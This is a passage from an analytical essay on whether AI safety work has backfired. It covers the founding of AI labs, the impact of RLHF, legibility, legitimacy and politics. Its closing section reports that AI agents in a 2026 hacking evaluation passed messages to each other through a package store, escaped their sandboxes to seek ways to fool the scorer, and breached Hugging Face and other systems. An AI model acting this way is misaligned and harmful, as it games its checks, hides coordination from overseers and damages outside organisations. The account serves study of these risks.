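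Such experiments cannot measure her other side effects. Cheaper alignment training might lead a company to release a system earlier, or lead a careless competitor to do some alignment training when it would otherwise have done none. A government might treat good test results as a reason to delay regulation, or as proof that it can demand the same tests from everyone. To measure these effects as Chen and colleagues measured refusals, researchers would need to compare the AI industry with a similar one, with its own companies and governments, in which nobody had invented the method.

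## Case histories of field growth and new AI companies

Critics of safety work often point to the side effect that warnings about dangerous AI persuaded some people that powerful AI was possible and important, and those people went on to build or fund it. There is good evidence that this happened, but it is much harder to work out how much sooner powerful AI will arrive as a result. Researchers can only trace how the AI industry began, because there is no second one to compare it with.

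### DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take superhuman AI seriously, and he became the best-known writer to warn that it could kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the same post, reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested him and many others in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was far from respectable, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

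Altman witnessed OpenAI's founding but not DeepMind's. He may also have been teasing, since Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him two months before. But there are other sources for the DeepMind story. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, helping to connect the company with Thiel, and strongly influencing Thiel's early AI investments. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, also says Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

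Some of this influence may not be a side effect of safety work. Hagey recounts that Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI faster, and only later became convinced that it would be a disaster. An investor or scientist could have adopted his early enthusiasm without sharing his later fear.

Without the introduction, DeepMind's founders would have needed another backer, and finding one might have taken years if hardly anyone took AGI seriously. But Google was also building its own research group, Google Brain. OpenAI estimated in 2017 that Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. So DeepMind's absence would probably have delayed the field less than its achievements might suggest.

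### OpenAI and Anthropic

The evidence for OpenAI is much better because its founders' emails became public through a lawsuit. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The next month he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains these messages and Altman's plan to require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

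The new laboratory immediately drove up pay for AI talent. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his recruits. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk told his co-founder Greg Brockman to go even higher, because DeepMind would "whip" them if they didn't get the best people in the world.

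By July 2017, OpenAI's safety mission had become an argument for racing. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in its reply to Musk, co-founder Ilya Sutskever listed what the company needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to get the best AI results each year, expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 staff to 200 by 2020, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

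Musk and OpenAI disputed the founders' motives at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against the company. Musk testified that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's, and that Google had no counterbalance at the time. OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk really cared about beating Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI also argued that Musk had accepted a for-profit company while he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, and KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that Musk planned to appeal.

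The private emails are better evidence than either side's testimony, although the parties influenced which ones became public. In the emails, fear of dangerous AI is hard to separate from rivalry with Google, because a main fear was that Google would build such AI first. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk put about $38 million into OpenAI between December 2015 and May 2017. If he would not have given this money without worrying about AI risk, it counts as a side effect of the work of the people who made him worry, even if he also wanted to beat Google.

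Most of OpenAI's first recruits would probably have worked on AI anyway. According to Brockman's notes on pay, Facebook verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year, and DeepMind offered $250,000 to another. At first OpenAI mainly moved researchers between groups of AI developers. Its larger effect came later, when it bet on huge language models and turned them into a product. The transformer, the design behind those models, came from Google researchers doing ordinary work on language. Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training (training a model to predict text before adapting it to other tasks) at OpenAI for reasons unrelated to alignment, though OpenAI existed partly because of worries about AI risk.

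People who worry about AI disagree sharply about the result. Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". Others think OpenAI and DeepMind leading the field turned out better than the likely alternatives, such as AGI being built by a finance firm or a large company with no interest in safety.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company devoted to AI safety. They had already been building large language models at OpenAI, so their move at first added little to the number of people advancing AI, but it created a competitor that needed its own investors and computers. If they had stayed, OpenAI might have been more cautious, or it might have gone faster with a larger team. Anthropic's defenders credit it with making safety commitments that other companies could copy.

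### The safety field next to the industry

The safety field has also grown, from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 650 in 2023, 900 in 2024 and 1,100 in 2025, according to the reference page *Safety Research & Resources*. The 2025 figure covers more than 70 organisations that explicitly describe themselves as working on AI safety, with about 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours counts more broadly, including researchers at universities and the big AI companies, and estimates "several thousand people". The broader count matters here because it includes people at AI companies, who work closest to capabilities.

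Funding figures are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, whose summaries a language model writes, puts annual funding for AI safety at $150 million to $400 million and funding for capabilities at 10,000 times as much, which would be $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year. In an online argument, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including what companies such as Google reinvested in their own AI work. If he is right, that was roughly 500 to 3,300 times the wiki's figure for safety funding. Investors valued OpenAI alone at $852 billion by April 2026, though a company's valuation is not a measure of its annual spending.

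Christiano argued that safety researchers are too few to speed AI up much by accident. This is persuasive about their own research, but the industry is so large that attracting even a small share of its funding could do harm. If worries about AI risk brought in 0.1% of a $200 billion annual total, that would be $200 million a year, about as much as the whole safety field spends.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

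Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of a safety method that became commercially useful. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. He wanted to find ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided, such as having two systems debate in front of a human. All these methods depend on learning from expensive human judgments, which most researchers he talked to considered impractical. RLHF was meant to show that the first step worked. By the time he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, some of his team had begun applying RLHF to the company's products.

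OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users by January. Habryka attributes most of this success to RLHF, since he sees little other difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier. Christiano gives more credit to the free chat window and better underlying models, and thinks ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

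OpenAI used the full RLHF procedure for text-davinci-003 but not for the similar text-davinci-002. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, though the models' training may have differed in other ways too. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and he concluded that RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a product. But this relied on an outsider's guess about the training, and another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the chatbot badly. RLHF probably mattered most for avoiding embarrassing answers, which average scores on ordinary tasks hardly measure.

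Christiano defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems before solving the easy ones, that RLHF is an ingredient of more ambitious methods, and that implementing it taught people how to implement later ideas. His wild guess about the harm was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI sped AI up by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days. He added that if safety researchers withheld useful methods, companies would later discover how capable their models were and catch up more abruptly.

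Habryka at first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities, which Christiano called totally unreasonable. They then found that they were defining investment differently, and Christiano was happy to accept the figure as 2 to 5 per cent of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and that Google and Microsoft would now race each other. These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF is responsible for only part of its effect.

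Another critic told Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied, correctly, that doing something sooner can matter a lot, and that a harmful effect still has to be compared with the benefits.

Habryka's complaint is harder to answer. He says people defended RLHF by claiming both that nobody else would have done the safety research for some time and that somebody else would soon have produced the commercial gains. These claims are compatible if companies had little use for RLHF in 2018 and would have developed it once it was profitable. The early work would then have given safety researchers a few years' head start and given companies very little. But Christiano admits that the head start was less useful than he had hoped. The more ambitious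 methods needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected to show interesting results, so he could have waited. He also thinks the best argument that he did harm is about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, rather than about RLHF.

### How many months, and how much risk per month

Suppose RLHF research lowered p by 300 microdooms (chances in a million of catastrophe) through its intended effect. If it also made powerful AI arrive *m* months sooner, and each month lost raises p by *r* microdooms, the net reduction is

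300 − *m* × *r*.

The table uses three values of *m*. The first, about three days, is similar to Christiano's guess about his own work. The others, about two weeks and three months, are within his range and Habryka's for ChatGPT. The benefit and the values of *r* are invented.

| Acceleration | Each month adds 1,000 | Each month adds 100 | Each month removes 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 months | +200 | +290 | +310 |
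| 0.5 months | −200 | +250 | +350 |
| 3 months | −2,700 | 0 | +600 |

If each month of speedup adds 1,000 microdooms, the work does net harm once it speeds AI up by more than nine days; at 100 microdooms a month, the threshold is three months. Both values are believable. If ten more years of preparation would lower p by 10 percentage points, the average month is worth about 830 microdooms, and if they would lower it by 1 point, the average is 83. The last column is for people who agree with Christiano that slower progress now leads to more sudden progress later, and who think this outweighs the lost preparation time.

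The harm from losing time also depends on when it is lost. If ChatGPT and everything after it had come a week earlier, the lost week would have been a quiet one before ChatGPT, when few people were working to reduce the risk. Christiano makes a similar point about 2018. But if ChatGPT's success brought in money that shortened the years after it, the lost weeks come when many more researchers could have used them to study models close to the dangerous ones. Habryka's worry about a race between Google and Microsoft is mostly about this second kind of loss, so a week lost in his estimate may do more damage than a week lost in Christiano's.

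The same calculation applies to the founding of companies, which could have sped up AI by far more months. If the whole safety field lowers p by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, speeding up AI by ten months would cancel this benefit if each month adds 1,000 microdooms. If each month adds 100, it would take more than eight years of acceleration. If worries about AI risk were necessary for the founding of both DeepMind and OpenAI, ten months doesn't seem far-fetched to me as an upper estimate, but eight years does.

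Founding a new AI company also changes who builds the most powerful systems and how many rivals they have, which could raise or lower p even if it doesn't change when those systems are built.

### Do past reversals predict more?

DiGiovanni treats this history as a warning about present judgments. Early efforts to raise awareness of AI risk presumably seemed clearly good to those who made them, but they may have backfired by helping AI companies get started and by filling models' training data with stories of misaligned AI. Similarly, telling people that farmed animals are intelligent sounds good for animals, but it may lead people to eat a larger number of smaller ones. Building up effective altruism looked like an easy choice until the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's main donors, caused a backlash. He infers from these reversals that more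 are probably coming.

Ben West, who had replied to Tomasik in 2014, challenged this in July 2026 during DiGiovanni's *AMA*. He asked for the clearest case in which people were confident something was good, then learned of a new consideration and became confident it was bad. He doubted that raising awareness of AI risk was such a case, because he guessed that most people involved had always thought it might do harm.

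DiGiovanni answered that this sets the bar too high. People can be very uncertain and still believe that their work is good in expectation. If a new consideration changes that belief, the belief was fragile, and their current beliefs may be fragile too.

West's main reply was that the considerations weren't new. Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. At a conference in 2015, someone told West that Yudkowsky's institute was doing net harm for this reason. West had also read about the problem of smaller animals in a 2007 essay by Tomasik. In his view, people "mis-estimated a known risk factor". He added that effective altruists used to talk a lot about undiscovered considerations that could change everything, and that today's discussions are mostly more precise versions of those from 2016.

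DiGiovanni replied that many of these people had only a coarse awareness of the danger. They knew that publicity might backfire, but they gave this too little weight because they couldn't picture the specific steps. The history of OpenAI fits this quite well. Someone could know that warnings may attract developers without foreseeing that a worried billionaire would fund a rival to DeepMind, that the rival would need billions of dollars, and that its chatbot would set off a race.

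But the founders did foresee some of the steps. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever accurately restated the concern that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, openness helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. The founders were aware of the danger in detail and then made a judgment about how to handle it, as West would expect.

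West has the better account of the AI cases, but it is only partly reassuring, because a known danger whose size people misjudge can do as much harm as one they never imagined. People can at least study a known danger, as Habryka and Christiano did when they worked through their estimates for ChatGPT.

DiGiovanni's inference also depends on how often people reverse their judgments, but he lists only the reversals and not the judgments that survived. Five reversals out of ten would support the inference much more strongly than five out of 500. No one has established that raising awareness of AI risk did net harm. Whether it belongs on his list depends on the same unknown months and risks as the RLHF calculation.

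Another participant, Mal Graham, thought recent examples were the wrong place to look. Graham argued that the risk of being surprised by something unforeseen may be small over the next 10 to 50 years but overwhelming over a thousand. As an example, Graham said that people searching for eternal life discovered gunpowder and could not have imagined modern war. West agreed that a lack of past reversals doesn't rule out future ones, but he noted that research on how long historical effects persist generally finds weaker effects than people might imagine.

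Graham's distinction somewhat favours safety work, because an AI catastrophe could happen within decades and most of the side effects on p would too. DiGiovanni argues that even a short period can be hard to predict, because if AI speeds up technology enough, the next ten years could be as hard to foresee as the whole 20th century was in 1900. His argument gives more reason to doubt predictions about what happens once very powerful AI exists than predictions about which companies will form before then and who will fund them.

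## Effects on the industry's legitimacy and on politics

Warnings about AI helped start some of the companies that now build the most powerful systems. Safety research may also help those companies by making their work look responsible. Critics think this raises p, because people who feel reassured demand fewer precautions. Supporters think it lowers p, because a company with a good reputation for safety can persuade rivals and governments to take more precautions. Both sides can point to events in 2026, but they mostly have to guess why companies and politicians acted as they did.

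### How reassurance could raise the risk

Suppose the alignment researcher's test for hidden goals works and her employer announces it. Legislators, engineers and executives conclude that hidden goals are now a smaller danger. The legislators drop a bill that would have made companies admit inspectors, the engineers stop running slower checks, and the executives release the next model three months early. If the precautions they gave up would have removed more risk than the test does, p rises.

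All of these people could be right about the test, and safety might still not improve. Executives may accept a certain level of risk and release each model as soon as its risk falls below that level. A better test then lets them release the model sooner without making it safer. Overconfidence makes this worse. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky lists a false sense of security among the ways alignment research could do harm.

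The effect on regulators is hard to observe. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. California sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control". ITPro concluded in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that political pressure had forced the company to act, though OpenAI said only that the assessments supported its commitments under a White House agreement. Neither explanation establishes whether the announcement made any legislator more lenient. Researchers could describe the assessments to a random half of a group of legislative staff, then ask the whole group about mandatory inspections. The difference between the two halves' answers would measure how much the assessments reassured staff, but researchers would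 still need voting records to find out whether that reassurance changed any laws.

Complacency inside a company would be easier for insiders to detect. Before each round of tests, staff could predict how badly the new model would behave. If their predictions became too optimistic after the company adopted a new safety method, that would be a sign of complacency, especially if the company also dropped older checks. Safety work could also reduce complacency, since a test that keeps catching bad behaviour should make people more careful.

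In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. In *AI #190*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company hadn't given a good explanation and described safety culture at the leading companies as broken. The firings are consistent with his view, but they aren't evidence that safety research made anyone complacent.

Finding out whether safety work brings releases forward would require a company's internal records of what was delaying each model and what happened to the release date once staff fixed the problem.

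### Problems that decision-makers can see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving some safety problems can lead companies to release AI systems before other problems are solved. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or easily overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem is plainly unsolved, but they may well release one with illegible problems because they don't know about them. Solving a legible problem therefore removes what was delaying the release and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai concludes that solving legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

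*Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists problems its author has tried to make legible, including the danger that advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power, and the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

By Dai's argument, a training method that removed hidden goals would be suspect, because hidden goals are already a fairly legible problem. He would welcome an alignment researcher's test that found hidden goals in a model everyone thought was safe, because it would make a problem more visible. But the same test would have the effect he fears when models passed it.

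Several readers doubted that leaders wait for anyone to solve legible problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if everyone could see that it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

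The disagreement is about how likely the company was to delay release until the legible problem was solved. Suppose that solving the problem lowers the risk of catastrophe by 300 microdooms (chances in a million) if the company would have released the system on the same date anyway. If the company would have waited for a solution, the legible problem was never going to cause a catastrophe. Solving it sooner then only brings the release forward, which adds, say, 100 microdooms because it leaves less time to work on the illegible problems. The work does net harm if the company had more than a 75 per cent chance of waiting. If the lost time adds 900 microdooms instead, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

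Companies do sometimes delay training. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, from November 2026 to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and no safety incident had caused the delay. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 after its agents attacked outside systems. These delays put off training by weeks, whereas Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back a finished system until they think it is safe. A list of each model's known problems at release would be better evidence of whether they do this. If companies regularly release models with serious known problems, solving those problems does little to speed up their release.

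One reader distrusted any argument that people shouldn't make something better because others will respond badly. Dai answered that capabilities researchers could defend their own work the same way, by trusting everyone else to use it safely. This reply is fair, but it shows only that other people's reactions count, not that they outweigh the improvement.

Dai also anticipates Christiano's defence that researchers must solve some easy, legible problems before they can solve harder ones. He would respond by asking whether there are even less legible problems that are safer to work on.

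### Does safety work make the first failure worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more general argument. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a death. They think AI safety may work like the chalk, and they use four premises:

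- A safety failure is certain to happen, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exclude from it ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

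An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety measures always depend on fallible people and equipment. They add that near-perfect safety requires very precise control, while almost any use of great power can do damage. If a powerful AI helps with safety, its help and its capacity for harm may stay roughly balanced, but even a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

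Others accept that a failure will happen and try to limit the damage, as a net would if the climber fell. Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage is usually harder to undo than to prevent, and that measures to limit it may also delay the failure until AI is more powerful. But they grant that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them as she fell. This concession is important because many safety measures might both prevent failures and make them less severe.

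Another reply is that later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but it is obviously right if the town and the city will be destroyed anyway. They respond that an early AI disaster might lead to precautions that prevent a later one. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding and so bring the final disaster sooner.

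Whether a safety measure reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe can depend on what people would learn from an early failure. In an example with invented numbers, the measure prevents an early failure that has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but not a later failure that has a 20 per cent chance. If developers would carry on as before after the early failure, the total chance of catastrophe without the measure is 24 per cent, so the measure does good. If there is more than about a 21 per cent chance that the early failure would lead people to remove the later danger completely, the measure does harm. A measure that also had a good chance of preventing the later failure could be worthwhile even if people learn quickly from small disasters.

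Researchers could partly measure how often people learn from small failures by following AI incidents for several years and counting how many led to lasting precautions and how many to only a brief pause. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was one of two things that convinced him AI development must slow down. Nobody died in that attack, so an influential person can evidently learn from an event far smaller than the failures Cappelen and colleagues describe. But his change of mind doesn't establish that the industry will change as much.

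### Legitimacy as a source of influence

Amodei is also the best-known defender of the opposite view, that a respected safety effort makes everyone more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". He argues that a careful and successful company attracts good staff, and its rivals copy its practices to compete. He asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

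His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. A better test would compare how quickly rivals adopted practices Anthropic introduced with how quickly they adopted practices from elsewhere. Any benefit would then have to exceed the harm from the acceleration he admits. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races, and that this is a bad trade-off if its safety standards are still far too low.

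People inside the companies can also use their position to ask for outside help. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI capabilities might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the number of signatures at launch, which later rose to 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. The statement is some evidence against general complacency, though signatories may worry more than their colleagues.

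Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and the US and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too.

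The letter may not have led to the essay, even though the essay borrows its title and links to it. Amodei gives different reasons, namely the attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. The letter and the essay may also have come out of the same discussions inside Anthropic. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions ranging from the view that the essay was marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing to the view that pacing isn't nearly enough.

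In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anyone who had treated the old pledge as a substitute for law was relying on something Anthropic could withdraw. It is much harder to establish whether any legislator did so.

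In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Because the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, critics could see it as a way to avoid regulation. President Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown before the companies signed, so the accord didn't cause his opposition, though it may have made that opposition easier to defend.

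Since October, companies have kept some of these promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have office space, company hardware and internal tools, and can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions.

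OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Transluce, one of its four assessors, agreed to a six-week pilot to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the assessments but says they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI also published a measure of how well its basic models predict text over time and suggested using it to track progress. The July letter requested this sort of technical tool, though the measure doesn't slow progress by itself.

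The evaluators are the best evidence that legitimacy can produce influence. METR could take up the offer because people had spent years learning to evaluate models, and Anthropic's public commitment made it embarrassing for rivals to refuse. The Hugging Face attack, the accord and the threat of regulation also put pressure on rivals, so nobody can say how much of the change came from Anthropic's example. Observers could judge whether the evaluators lower p by counting the problems the evaluators find that lead a company to change or delay a model. They should also look for politicians who cite the evaluators as a reason to vote against compulsory tests.

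Amodei doesn't consider voluntary action enough. His second essay, from 30 November, proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, and limits on capabilities when safety measures fall behind. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, InfoCom reported. The pretraining delay of six weeks or more may matter more. It is longer than Christiano's estimate of the time lost to ChatGPT and close to the low end of Habryka's, but it slows the whole field by less if other companies continue.

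Mowshowitz supports most of the proposals but worries that companies could satisfy the letter of such rules while ignoring their purpose. He thinks Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept another that it treats as the real one.

### Polarisation

Safety advocates who enter politics can also make enemies. Karnofsky says this happens because, for anything they try to do about AI, some coalition wants the exact opposite. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden official who said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as close to the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". Leading the Future, a network of political campaign groups backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million.

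Transformer blames the safety movement for working in private and leaving public debate to industry lobbyists and populists. That may be right, but an industry with so much money at stake would probably have opposed costly regulation anyway. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. The article suggests that such violence was foreseeable when people warned of the danger without building a broad political movement. One attack is too little evidence for this view, or for the opposite view that a larger movement would inspire more violence.

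Advocates disagree about whether to build that movement. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a populist campaign would drop extinction from its demands and damage experts' credibility. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will act on AI in any case and that organised groups will decide what the law contains. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI, so a popular campaign would at least have to start with another concern.

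The response to Amodei's second essay was hostile on both the right and the left. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), in the conservative magazine *National Review*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that AI safety experts thought the proposal was too weak, and that Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

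A moderate proposal can do harm if it takes support from a stronger one. Suppose a moderate law would lower p by 1,000 microdooms and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, for an expected reduction of 300. A ban would lower p by 10,000 and has a 5 per cent chance. If campaigning for the moderate law reduces the ban's chance to 3 per cent, the campaign still lowers p by an expected 100 microdooms, but if it reduces that chance to 1 per cent, the campaign raises p by 100. The campaign could also make a ban more likely by getting legislators used to regulating AI.

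Safety advocates also compete for attention and money with researchers in AI ethics, who work more on present harms such as discrimination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,550 papers from the two fields. They found shared concerns about transparency and weak governance, which could be the basis for an alliance. They also warn that people may use the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do. Thorstad complains that lobbying about extinction caused a backlash against other AI rules, which would be a worse outcome because it hurts both fields.

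Hostility from both ends of politics isn't yet polarisation by party, in which voters' support for safety rules increasingly depends on their party. Pollsters could measure polarisation by asking about the same rules every year. They could also attribute one proposal at random to an AI executive, a senator or a scientist, and see whether the named source affects Democrats' and Republicans' support differently.

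Failed predictions could also cause a backlash. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects some people to dismiss all concerns about AI safety if 2027 passes without radical change, even though most of those who warned about 2027 called it only a possibility. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people about safety rules before and after 2027.

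## Safety tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

Safety work can also hurt people directly. In 2026, developers and a British government institute tested AI models for dangerous hacking skills, and some models attacked real organisations instead of the practice targets. The damage was tiny compared with a catastrophe, but it affected people who had not agreed to take part. It also led companies to slow some of their work.

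### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a program with a weakness and has to build a working attack. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking to find out the most the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from everything else.

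Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They then exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the store as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, think the agents mainly wanted clues about how to fool the program that scored their work.

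Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live system. They also took passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. In the process, they misused an account belonging to a customer of another company and broke into someone else's application on the cloud service Modal.

OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the software store. Staff rebuilt the store and restarted the hacking tests two days later.

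It is hard to believe that the Hugging Face breach was a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face announced it five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. Some commentators did suspect a stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had ended in break-ins at three organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

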